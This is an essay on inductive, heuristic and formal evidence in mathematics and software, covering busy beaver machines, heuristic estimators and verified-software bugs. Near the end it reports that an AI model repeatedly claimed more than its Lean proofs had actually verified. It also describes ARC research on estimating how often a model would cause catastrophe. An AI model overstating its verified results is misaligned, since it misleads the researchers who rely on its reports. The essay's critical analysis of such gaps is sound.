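In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Allen Brady, who had proved the value of S(4), the maximum for four-state machines that halt, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this to be the five-state maximum. In 2020, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson conjectured that S(5) = 47,176,870 because thirty years had passed without a new record. His inductive argument reached the correct conclusion. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online collaboration, most of whose contributors had no academic post, proved it in 2024. Coq, a program that checks formal proofs, verified the proof. The proof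 settles whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts, which is enough to cover all five-state machines. Thirteen of them needed individual proofs that they never halt.

One of the thirteen, known as Skelet #1, begins to repeat itself only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. An observer who waited to see the repetition before believing that the machine never halts would never have seen it, although the belief was true. Informal judgments about runs had also done well in the four-state case. Brady read long printouts of the last unsettled machines' behaviour and reported that it was "determined to the author's satisfaction" that none would stop. The Coq proof confirmed his value for S(4).

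But extrapolating the waiting time from one class to the next would have failed badly. Nothing about 1, 6, 21 and 107 suggests that the next value is over 47 million. The longest-running six-state machine known to halt takes more steps than a tower of exponents 2^2^2… whose height is a tower of 65,536 twos. No physical computer could run a program long enough to show, by waiting alone, that it is not such a machine. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6), partly because of machines such as Antihydra, which probably never halts, though this has not been proved.

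Machines with more states can test famous conjectures. One with 25 states checks even numbers one after another and halts only if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. A long run is evidence that this machine will never halt only to the extent that the numbers it has checked are evidence about the numbers it hasn't.

### Are checked numbers a fair sample?

In 1919, the mathematician George Pólya sorted numbers by whether they have an odd or even number of prime factors, counting repeated factors each time. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has an odd number and 10 = 2 × 5 has an even number. The philosopher Alan Baker (2024) recounts in *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics* that Pólya checked every n from 2 to 1,500 and found that at least half of the numbers from 1 to n had an odd number of prime factors. Pólya conjectured that this holds for every n above 1.

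C. B. Haselgrove proved the conjecture false in 1958, and in 1980 Minoru Tanaka showed that it first fails at n = 906,150,257. A program that checked each n from 2 upwards and halted at the first failure would check more than 900 million numbers before halting. Pólya's 1,500 checks were also far from independent. Each new number changes the odd kind's lead by exactly one, so if that lead is 20, the next 20 checks cannot fail.

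Baker (2007), in *Is There A Problem Of Induction For Mathematics?*, argued that checked instances give no support to a claim about every number, because every sample is biased. People can check only numbers small enough to write in ordinary notation, including exponents. Infinitely many numbers lie beyond that range, and size affects a number's properties. Primes and squares, for example, become rarer as numbers grow. The same worry applies to any unfinished run, since an observer has seen only its earliest steps.

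Other examples also favour Baker's argument. Alexander Paseau (2021) notes in *Arithmetic, enumerative induction and size bias* that a standard estimate of how many primes lie below x is too high in every case checked so far. But J. E. Littlewood proved in the 1910s that the estimate is sometimes too low. The first x for which this happens is no larger than about 1.4 × 10^316.

Sean Walsh and Daniel Waxman have replied that scientific samples are biased in a similar way, because everything we observe is near us in space and time, yet we still trust scientific induction. Baker answers that we know size makes a difference to numbers, but have no similar reason to think that distance from us makes a difference to physical objects. This seems right, but it shows only that the evidence may be weak. If a false conjecture had any chance of failing among the checked numbers, finding no counterexample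 there should raise our confidence at least slightly, provided we gave the conjecture some probability to begin with. For a conjecture like Pólya's, the increase may be very small.

Paseau argues this point using probabilities. Let pᵢ be the probability that the conjecture holds for the number i, given that it holds for all smaller numbers. The probability that it holds for every number is the product of all the pᵢ. This infinite product can be positive only if the pᵢ approach 1. So anyone who gives the conjecture a positive probability must be less confident about the first unchecked number than about all but finitely many of the later ones.

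The same is true of blocks of numbers. In Paseau's illustration, someone is 70% confident of a conjecture, and checking a first block of small numbers would raise this only to 70.1%. At most 248 later blocks of the same size can then be more doubtful than the first. This is a reason to reject the view that larger numbers always make better evidence, though Paseau thinks one could still object that small numbers are too much alike. The limit also does not identify which blocks are more doubtful. If we divide the numbers into blocks of 1,500, Pólya's conjecture first fails in block 604,101.

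By 2024, Baker had given up his earlier conclusion. He still thinks small numbers are a biased sample, but now holds that the bias makes them a harder test. A supposed limit on human endurance is better supported if 1,000 professional athletes all fall short of it than if 1,000 people picked at random do, because athletes are more likely to exceed it. Baker argues that the numbers up to 1,000 are a similarly demanding test. They include many primes and squares, the smallest examples of most important properties, and rare combinations of properties. For example, 2 is the only even prime, and Goldbach's conjecture has to exclude it.

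This is a good reason to test small numbers first when a conjecture is about individual numbers. It is less convincing for Pólya's conjecture, which is about a running total. Every number, unusual or not, changes that total by one, and the total can take hundreds of millions of steps to change sign.

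## Evidence from how a program is built

Someone who reads the code of the machine that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, an even number N above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, can estimate how likely it is to halt. There are about N/2 ways to split N into two parts, and a number near N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N. If whether one part is prime has no bearing on the other, the expected number of splits into two primes is about

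N / (2(ln N)²).

For N = 1,000,000, this is about 2,600. If the splits are also independent, the chance that none of them works is below 1 in 10^1,000, and it keeps shrinking as N grows. So the most likely counterexamples are small, and computers have already checked every even number up to 4 × 10^18. For this conjecture, Baker seems right that small numbers are the hardest test.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes the rule behind such estimates. Someone who has probabilities for A and B, but knows nothing about how they are related, should multiply them to estimate the probability of both, then revise the estimate if they find a connection. The paper calls this rule the presumption of independence and credits the mathematician Terence Tao with stating it in nearly the same form in 2012. An estimate reached this way is a heuristic argument.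 Unlike extrapolation, it gives a reason why the answer should come out as it does, unless the estimator has overlooked something.

There are 5,402 ways to write 1,000,000 as a sum of two primes, about twice the estimate. One reason is that if one part is odd, so is the other, which doubles its chance of being prime. The number 1,000,001 cannot be written as a sum of two primes at all, although the same formula gives about 2,600 ways. One part would have to be even, and the only even prime is 2, which leaves 999,999, a multiple of 3.

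The formula put the chance of that outcome below 1 in 10^1,000. Christiano and colleagues explain that the probabilities in a heuristic argument cover only how the result might vary if the parts really were independent. They leave out the possibility that someone will find a dependence. A tiny probability therefore doesn't measure how likely the argument is to be wrong.

### A circuit with six gates

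The method is easiest to follow on a small circuit. Let x, y and z be input bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. We work through the gates in order, treating the inputs to each gate as independent.

| Gate | Outputs 1 when | Estimated chance of a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | x or y is 1 | 3/4 |
| B | y or z is 1 | 3/4 |
| C | x and z differ | 1/2 |
| D | A and C are both 1 | 3/8 |
| E | B and C are both 1 | 3/8 |
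| Output | D and E differ | 30/64 |

The estimate is about 47%, but the true figure is 25%, because only two of the eight possible inputs produce a 1. Christiano and colleagues use a circuit with the same estimate and true value.

The error comes from gates that share inputs. D and E both depend on C. When C is 0, D, E and the output are all 0. When C is 1, which happens half the time, the output is 1 exactly when A and B differ. Treating A and B as independent gives 1/2 × 3/8, or about 19%. But A and B also share y. If y is 1, they agree. If y is 0, A equals x and B equals z, so they differ whenever C is 1. Accounting for y changes the estimate to 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, which is exact.

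It would be quicker to try all eight inputs when there are only three input bits. But with 256 bits, it would take about 2^256 random samples to distinguish an output probability of 2^−256 from one of 2^−512, while the gate-by-gate estimate needs only one small calculation per gate. For example, nobody could run SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles data into 256 bits, on enough inputs to estimate the probability that some 256-bit input gives an output of all zeros. If each of the 2^256 inputs has an independent 2^−256 chance of doing so, that probability is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

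### Antihydra

In 2024, two contributors to the online busy beaver project, known as mxdys and Racheline, worked out the behaviour of Antihydra, one of the undecided six-state machines. Thousands of machine steps can amount to one step of a simple rule, which bbchallenge, the project's website, explains in ordinary arithmetic. Start with 8 and repeatedly add half the number to itself, rounding down:

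8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202, …

The machine halts if there have ever been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones so far. This happens when a counter that starts at 0, gains 2 for each even number and loses 1 for each odd number reaches −1. After the nine numbers above, the counter is at 12.

Nobody knows a pattern in which numbers are odd, so the natural estimate treats each as a fair coin toss. The counter then behaves like a random walk that gains half a point per step on average. Let P(n) be the chance that it ever reaches −1 from n. The next step leads to n + 2 or n − 1 with equal probability, so

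P(n) = ½P(n + 2) + ½P(n − 1).

The solution that equals 1 at n = −1 and shrinks to 0 for large n is P(n) = r^(n+1), where r = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618.

An observer who knew the rule but not the starting number would therefore give a 62% chance that the machine halts. After the first nine numbers, the chance is about 0.2%. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* reports a simulation of 2^38 steps of the rule, about 275 billion, after which the counter was above 2^37. From there the chance of halting is below 10^−28,723,042,565. If Antihydra does run forever, the rule alone would have favoured the wrong answer. A long run is weak evidence without knowing the rule, but the rule and the run together are strong evidence that the machine never halts.

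The exponent, however, measures only chance. If someone assigned a one-in-a-trillion probability to a hidden pattern that eventually favours odd numbers, that probability would outweigh the calculated figure by a factor with more than 28 billion digits. The simulation gives some evidence against such a pattern, because the counter has grown at least as fast as expected from fair coin tosses.

For a proof, it would be enough to show that odd numbers never make up more than two-thirds of the sequence so far, even without showing that the sequence behaves randomly, but nobody has managed this. BusyBeaverWiki explains the difficulty by rewriting the sequence. Subtracting 1 from each number gives the whole-number parts of K, K × 3/2, K × (3/2)² and so on, for a fixed constant K. Whether one of these whole-number parts is odd depends on the fractional part of half the corresponding term. Mathematicians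 know very little about how the fractional parts of multiples of (3/2)^n are distributed, and a question that Kurt Mahler asked about them in the 1960s is still open.

*At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, October 2026) still described it as unknown whether Antihydra halts. The paper's system, based on Google's Gemini model, found arithmetic rules for eleven other undecided six-state machines and proved that the rules describe the machines exactly, but it did not settle whether those machines halt. In such cases, as with Antihydra, a proof covers the step from the machine to the arithmetic, and only the claim about the arithmetic relies on a heuristic argument.

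Busy beaver researchers say a machine "probviously" halts or doesn't halt when a probabilistic argument points strongly one way. Such an argument can favour halting in a way that watching an unfinished run never could. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists several machines that probviously halt, although no simulation has run them to the end. For one other machine, the estimate is a 2/5 chance of halting and a 3/5 chance of falling into a repeating pattern.

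### When the parts are not independent

Fermat's last theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is above 2. Before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, someone could have estimated the number of solutions by counting. There are roughly N² pairs a and b of size about N. The sum aⁿ + bⁿ is of size about Nⁿ, and the chance that a random number of that size is an n-th power is roughly 1/N^(n−1). The expected number of solutions of size N is therefore proportional to

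N² / N^(n−1) = N^(3−n).

If n is 4, this halves whenever N doubles, so the total is small. Christiano and colleagues put the initial probability of any solution at 2.8%. Checking a = 6 lowers this to 2.3%. Multiplying all three numbers in a solution by the same factor gives another solution, and accounting for this dependence lowers the probability to 1.4%. It then rises to 1.7% because fourth powers and sums of two fourth powers are both more common at the lower end of the range, and to 2.2% because every fourth power leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5. Checking a modest number of further cases leaves only about a 0.01% chance of a solution.

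For cubes, each doubling of N adds the same expected number of solutions, so the estimate predicts infinitely many. There should be about one with a and b up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to a million, but there are none. If the estimate were sound, the chance of finding none up to a million would be about 5%, so the lack of solutions gives some reason to doubt the estimate but doesn't refute it.

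The independence assumption fails because an algebraic identity turns any solution for cubes into a larger one. Every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimated probability of a solution falls from 1 to 0.

In 1769, Leonhard Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solution either. Here there are about N³ triples, each with a chance of about 1/N³, so the expected number is again the same for each doubling of N. This time the prediction was right. Noam Elkies disproved Euler's conjecture in 1988, and the smallest solution is

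95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

Trying every number up to 400,000 yields no solution to either equation, and the counting argument predicts infinitely many solutions to both, so only the algebra distinguishes them.

A subtler failure involves the prime numbers. In 1936, Harald Cramér proposed studying a random set that contains each whole number x above 2 independently with probability 1/ln x. If a statement almost certainly holds for this set, it probably holds for the primes. The model predicts about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes up to N that differ by 2. Allowing for divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and so on raises this estimate by about 32%, and the corrected estimate agrees well with actual counts.

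Helmut Maier proved in 1985 that Cramér's random model of the primes is wrong about short intervals. In Cramér's random set, for any fixed k above 2, the ratio of the actual to the expected number of members between x and x + (ln x)^k tends to 1 as x grows. For the primes, this ratio is above 1 by a fixed margin for infinitely many x, and below 1 by a fixed margin for infinitely many others. This is because the numbers left after removing all multiples of small primes are not spread evenly enough at this scale.

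One repair is to remove those multiples first and apply the random model only to what remains. But a general rule for such repairs is hard to state. Christiano and colleagues point out that people can reach any conclusion they like if they may add any true property of the primes to the model and treat everything else as random.

A heuristic estimate has no guaranteed limit on its error. It is right only if the parts are independent apart from the connections already taken into account. Looking for further connections and checking the estimate against small cases can both make that condition more credible. The method's popularity does not show how reliable it is. Christiano and colleagues looked at a sample of Wikipedia's pages on unsolved problems in number theory and guessed that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. Since the problems are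 unsolved, nobody can say how many of those arguments reach the right answer.

### Rules for revising an estimate

Christiano and colleagues ask for a program that evaluates heuristic arguments, much as Coq checks formal proofs. This program, a heuristic estimator, would take a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and output a best guess that reflects all the arguments.

The estimates are meant to behave like averages, so the estimate for a constant should be that constant, and the estimate for a sum should be the sum of the estimates. If there is a proof that a quantity is at least 0, its estimate should not be negative. Adding irrelevant arguments, repeating arguments or changing their order should not change an estimate. If no argument connects two quantities, the estimate for their product should be the product of their estimates.

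The authors knew of no estimator that meets all of these requirements, even though the requirements look modest. One simple estimator always takes the midpoint between the best proven upper and lower bounds. If nobody can prove anything about two yes-or-no facts, it gives a probability of 1/2 to each of the four combinations of answers. These probabilities add up to 2, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one combination must hold. The authors' best attempt, which tracks dependence between the parts of a calculation, often gives probabilities below 0 or above 1.

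No estimator could ensure that every valid argument improves the estimate. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, and the estimate for their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1. If B and C both turn out to be −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof has made the estimate worse. Someone could therefore mislead an estimator with only valid arguments by choosing which ones to present. A reader of a heuristic argument also needs to know how hard its author looked for opposing considerations, whereas a formal proof is equally good whoever supplies it.

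*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) adds the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Its example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the integers from 101 to 120. Before any calculation, the expected value of each digit is 4.5, so the estimate is 90. Calculating that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and finding that the next is 4 brings it back to 90. After all 20 digits, it reaches the true value, 78. At the start, the estimator should not expect its later estimates to be higher or lower than 90, because if it did, it could already have changed its estimate.

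Let G(Y | Π) be the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π. If Π′ is a smaller set contained in Π, the principle requires

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

A related condition is that the error in one estimate should be uncorrelated with the estimator's other estimates. Otherwise, adding some multiple of another estimate to the first would improve it.

An estimator could satisfy the equation trivially by treating questions about its own output as a special case. Christiano and colleagues therefore also considered an external test, which requires the estimator's errors to average zero across a known collection of problems and to be uncorrelated with chosen predictors across that collection. For one problem about products of correlated random quantities, they proved that computing the linear estimator the test requires is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary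 logical formula. Estimators that pass the test approximately can be much easier to compute, at least under some assumptions about the predictors.

### Does every coincidence have an explanation?

Heuristic arguments would be of limited use if programs often behaved surprisingly for no discoverable reason. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics do have reasons. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this suggestion into a precise conjecture about circuits.

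The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs, with 3n bits going in and 3n coming out. There are 2^(2n) inputs ending in n zeros. If the outputs were random, each of these inputs would have a 2^−n chance of giving an output that also ends in n zeros, so we would expect about 2^n such outputs. If n is 10, that is 1,024, and the chance of getting none is about 1 in 10^445. A circuit with none would be an extremely unlikely coincidence unless something in its structure explained it.

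The conjecture is that some fast checking program accepts a reasonably short explanation for every circuit with this property, but accepts no explanation for 99% of random circuits. The checker may be wrong about the remaining 1%, so an accepted explanation is weaker than a proof. This weaker standard matters because complexity theorists doubt that every true claim of this kind has a short proof. If the conjecture is false, some circuits have very unlikely behaviour that no short, quickly checkable explanation would reveal. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture.

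Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose testing the idea on neural networks as well. A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds up the results, and applies a function to the total. Dunbar and Aaronson showed that very wide networks with random weights give nearly independent outputs for different inputs exactly when this function is nonlinear and averages zero over a normal distribution. Such networks therefore provide a baseline against which a surprising regularity would stand out.

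### Estimating what a neural network will do

Anyone with a network's weights has its complete code, but proofs about the behaviour of large networks are rarely feasible, and sampling reveals little about very rare outputs. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared ways to estimate how often such outputs occur in small language models with one, two and four layers. For each of eight kinds of random input text, they ran about four billion inputs to obtain reference values. They then selected words and word fragments that the models ranked first on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, which gives plain sampling less than a 1% chance of finding an output that occurs once in ten million runs.

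One of their methods splits the network's final internal state into two parts and treats them as independent. It can then pair any first part with any second part, so 65,536 runs give about four billion combinations. This method beat plain sampling, but the best methods used importance sampling, which generates inputs that make the rare output more likely and then corrects for that bias. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this work, also reports that methods using the network's internals beat plain sampling. The advantage of importance sampling suggests that most of the gain came from finding better inputs to run, rather than from understanding the network's structure well enough to avoid running them.

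The Center has since adopted random sampling as the benchmark its methods should beat. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* seeks an algorithm that takes an explanation of a network's structure and estimates the average of some quantity computed from the network's outputs. The explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that such structural methods can always do at least as well as random sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the intended use, which is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

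A single unit shows why calculating an average can be better than estimating it from samples. Suppose the unit's total has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the unit replaces negative totals with 0. Its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 random samples would typically be off by about 0.006, and halving that error would take four times as many samples.

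In a network, the units also depend on one another. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports a method that accounts for this dependence by passing an approximate probability distribution from layer to layer. It tracks the dependence with cumulants, which extend covariance from two quantities to larger groups. The method refines the one that gave impossible probabilities in 2022. For the simplest kind of wide network, it was more accurate than sampling, both in theory and in experiments, and it did not require running the network on any inputs.

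These networks were untrained and had random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by mathematical induction, with training as the inductive step, and predicts that this step will be much harder. Training adjusts all the weights together on the same data, so it can create many dependences that random weights lack. An estimator that misses one of them could be as wrong about a trained network as the counting argument was about cubes.

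## Whether a proof justifies belief in a different way

An estimate based on a program's structure can be wrong because its author overlooked a dependence, a mistake that a correct formal proof rules out. But anyone who relies on a proof has to believe that it is correct, that it proves the statement they care about, and that the running program matches the one in the proof. The evidence for these beliefs is largely inductive. Computer scientists and philosophers have disagreed since the 1970s about what this means for the value of proof.

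### The dispute over program verification

Program verification means proving that a program meets its specification. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that program verification was bound to fail, because a proof alone does little to make mathematicians believe a theorem. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw in it eleven years later. In the 1970s, an American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same topological object, and neither could find the mistake in the other's proof. De Millo and colleagues held that a theorem becomes credible when other mathematicians explain it to one another, restate it, generalise it and use it in their own work.

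Nobody would do this for a proof about a payroll program. The proof might run to thousands of lines, contain no interesting idea and have no bearing on any other program, so people could only take it on faith. De Millo and colleagues added that a user's requirements are informal and a specification is formal, so the step from one to the other must be informal. They also argued that proving a program agrees with its specification has value only if the two were produced independently, but in practice programmers keep adjusting each to fit the other.

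The same journal printed replies six months later, in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). W. D. Maurer, who taught verification, conceded that nobody can prove that a program does what its users want. A verified program might still send out a cheque for $0.00 because its specification didn't forbid it. But a proof would rule out errors where the program departs from its specification. Maurer also pointed out that nobody reads the machine code that a compiler produces. People trust the compiler, and they could come to trust a proof checker in the same way.

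Leslie Lamport's reply compared testing to geometry before Euclid, when people could only try out a theorem on a few diagrams. He wrote that a program without an argument for its correctness was like a conjecture. He later explained that he meant his *Letter to the Editor* (1979) as a plea for the journal to stop publishing algorithms without such an argument.

De Millo and colleagues responded that there was no objective evidence that verification was as effective as ordinary testing. This was a fair complaint, and the replies contained no such evidence.

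The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in a 1988 article, which *Program Verification* (Fetzer, 2001) reprints. He argued that no proof can guarantee what a machine will do. A proof is about an abstract program, in which each instruction has exactly the effect defined by the language. When a computer runs the program, the instructions become physical events, and only observation can show whether the circuits behave as described.

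Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, briefly refutes the claim that verification is impossible. If a specification allows every possible behaviour, any program provably meets it, even one running on real hardware. This is true, but such a specification is useless. Once a specification forbids some physical behaviour, the proof needs a premise about the machine.

McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, accepted that verification needs such premises. He listed five reasons why a verified program might still fail: the machine may break, its manual may describe it wrongly, the compiler or the proof checker may be faulty, or the specification may not describe what the customer wanted. His example was a program that clears aircraft to land. Whether it gives the right instruction for each signal it receives is a purely mathematical question, but safe landings also depend on sensors,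 radios and obedient pilots, so a proof of safety would need a theory of pilots and aircraft. McCarthy concluded that verification is a branch of applied mathematics and shares its philosophical problems.

Fetzer's point limits what a proof can establish, but it doesn't make proofs worthless. It also shows one advantage of testing, which exercises the program, the compiler and the physical machine together. A valid proof about a division program could have assumed that the Pentium chip worked correctly, and the program would still have given wrong answers because the chip was flawed.

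### Faults in verified software

Two later studies provide the kind of evidence that De Millo and colleagues had asked for. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Each program prints a number that summarises the result of its calculation. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the translations and compared the numbers. The C standard leaves the effect of some code undefined, so Csmith had to generate programs with only one correct result. If the numbers differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and a majority vote suggested which.

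A vote among compilers on the correct output would mislead if the compilers made the same mistakes, as many of Knight and Leveson's 27 program versions did. But Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output.

Over three years, they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had used Coq to prove that most of its translation steps preserve a program's meaning. Csmith found six mistranslations caused by CompCert's front end, which reads the C code and was not covered by the proof. In one, a function checked whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that is always 0 or 1. It should have returned 1, for "true", but CompCert's translation returned 0.

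Two other bugs arose because CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted the rule that a certain number must fit into 16 bits. CompCert could therefore produce invalid instructions. The assembler, which handles the next stage of translation, caught these instructions.

Csmith found bugs in the middle stages of every compiler tested except CompCert. These stages rewrite code to make it faster. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no mistranslations, after about six years of processor time.

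These test results are inductive evidence that the proof worked, but they cover only a sample of programs. Csmith did not generate programs with strings, recursion or floating-point numbers, for example. Regehr, who helped write Csmith, notes that confidence in CompCert also depends on whether its formal descriptions of C and the processor are right. Still, the tests were hard enough to be informative, since they found bugs in every unverified compiler tested.

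An unverified compiler can eventually pass the same tests. Yang and colleagues reported 202 bugs in LLVM, but by 2019 a million Csmith programs run overnight exposed none. That result is weaker evidence than CompCert's record, because LLVM's developers had spent years fixing the bugs Csmith found. Su reports in *EMI Testing* that another testing method found more than 1,000 bugs in three years in LLVM and GCC, which is also unverified.

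*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each system, several servers hold copies of the same data and follow a protocol, a set of rules for keeping the copies consistent. The researchers found the bugs by reading the code and testing the systems with disrupted networks and failing disks.

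| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and memory | 11 | A Verdi server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| Specification | 2 | A check in Chapar could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool could accept any program |

The tool bug was the most alarming. IronFleet's build tool stopped reading the verifier's report at the line that gave the number of errors, so it missed any later message that the program searching for proofs had crashed. The researchers noticed the bug because IronFleet came with incompatible library files that caused this crash, and the tool then approved even programs that asserted a falsehood.

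The other specification bug concerned repeated requests. IronFleet's servers recognised repeated requests and did not carry them out again, but the specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers did not consider this a bug, because they had never understood their specification to guarantee the feature.

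None of the 16 bugs was in a verified protocol, although the researchers had spent over eight months looking for such bugs. For comparison, they sampled 555 bug reports from four widely used unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs from a single year. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are larger and have far more users. Three systems is also a small sample. Even so, in both studies the verified parts were unusually reliable, and most of the bugs were in code or assumptions that the proofs did not cover.

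Fonseca and colleagues explain this by redundancy. A verified part violates a verified property only if a programmer makes a mistake and a matching mistake in the specification or the tools hides it. If each kind of mistake affects 1 in 100 requirements independently, they coincide in at most 1 in 10,000. But if one person misunderstands a requirement and then writes both the specification and the code, the mistakes always match, and the rate is 1 in 100 again. De Millo and colleagues were right that independence matters, as it does when a system runs several versions of a program and chooses the output by majority vote.

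### Proofs of the wrong statement

AI systems can now write long proofs for Lean, a proof checker like Coq. Lean can check the steps, but people still have to decide whether the formal statement matches what they meant. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh examined a collection of competition problems that researchers often use to compare AI provers. They found discrepancies between the formal statement and the original wording for more than half of the problems.

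A small difference can matter a lot. In November 2025, for example, Aristotle, an AI system made by the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for number 124 in an online catalogue of Paul Erdős's problems. Early reports said it had solved a problem that had been open for nearly 30 years.

The problem starts with a set of whole numbers d, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of these numbers, with each power of each number used at most once.

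If 1 counts as a power of each number, the proof is short. List all the powers in ascending order, and let x be the next one to be added to the list. For each d, the smallest power not yet on the list is at least x, so the powers of d already listed add up to at least

(x − 1)/(d − 1).

Adding this up over all the numbers d gives at least x − 1. So each new power is at most 1 more than the sum of everything before it. The possible totals therefore have no gaps, and every positive whole number is such a sum.

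Aristotle's proof was correct, but it did not answer a harder question posed in a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li, in which 1 does not count as a power. Each number's contribution to the sum is then smaller by 1, and the argument fails. With 3, 4 and 7, for example, there is no longer any way to make 5.

In 2026, a researcher used the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 to develop results about trust between logical inductors and had it verify them in Lean. Several times, the researcher found a large gap between what the model claimed and what Lean had verified, and expected that more remained. A gap can arise, for example, when someone adds assumptions to make a theorem easier to prove, because Lean will accept a proof of the weaker theorem. These cases show that Lean's acceptance of a proof is not enough to establish what the model claims, though they do not show how common such gaps are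 in AI-written proofs.

Programmers face a similar gap when they prove that a design is correct and then write the code separately. Raft, the protocol that Verdi uses, has a formal specification, but Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* notes that it is incomplete and that working versions depend on their programmers' assumptions. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in saying this, but Fonseca and colleagues found the same problem.

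### Can there be mathematical knowledge without proof?

De Millo and colleagues mentioned a view they attributed to "probabilists", that because any very long proof is at best probably correct, mathematicians might as well state some theorems with probabilities. Their example was Rabin's test for prime numbers. Twenty rounds of the Miller-Rabin test, with randomly chosen bases, leave a smaller chance of error than many published proofs.

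In *The Epistemic Status of Probabilistic Proof* (1997), the philosopher Don Fallis concluded that there is no epistemic reason, meaning one connected with finding out the truth, to reject such evidence. Certainty cannot be the reason, because mathematicians accept long proofs that may well contain mistakes. Insight into why a theorem is true cannot be the reason either, because they also accept proofs that are mostly calculation and provide little insight.

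Kenny Easwaran replied in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009) that ordinary proofs have a social advantage. An expert can be convinced by a published proof by considering its steps, without trusting its author. Easwaran called such proofs transferable. If an author instead publishes a list of bases for which a number passed the Miller-Rabin test, readers have to trust that the author chose the bases at random.

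For example, only 10 of the 560 possible bases fail to reveal that 561 is composite, so someone who picked a base at random would have a 1 in 56 chance of being misled. But a dishonest author could publish the bases 50, 101, 103 and 256, knowing that 561 passes the test with all of them, and claim to have picked them at random. Readers who repeated the calculations would find no mistake.

Readers could protect themselves by rerunning the test with their own random bases, although they would then rely on new evidence instead of the author's. Jeffrey Jackson argued in the same year, in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, that Easwaran's distinction fails. The author could narrow the gap by announcing the number and then taking the bases from a later public lottery draw. Readers would then have to trust the lottery instead of the author.

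Transferability also seems to be a matter of degree. Few people could check the proof of the fifth busy beaver value by reading it, since it covers more than 181 million machines. Others run Coq and trust the result, which is similar to running the Miller-Rabin test again. Easwaran's argument is also about what a community of mathematicians should accept, so it gives the person who picked the bases no reason to doubt the result.

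Paseau went further in *Knowledge of Mathematics without Proof* (2015), arguing that evidence short of proof can give knowledge of a mathematical claim. He added that some knowledge that mathematicians regard as deductive is not. For example, a mathematician who uses a published theorem without checking its proof relies on the word of its author and referees.

One objection to Paseau's view is that evidence from random tests is like the evidence that a lottery ticket will lose. Someone who holds one of a million tickets has excellent evidence that it will lose, but most people would say she does not know this before the draw. If a probability of 99.9999% is too low for knowledge, a slightly higher one should make no difference, so random tests could never give knowledge either.

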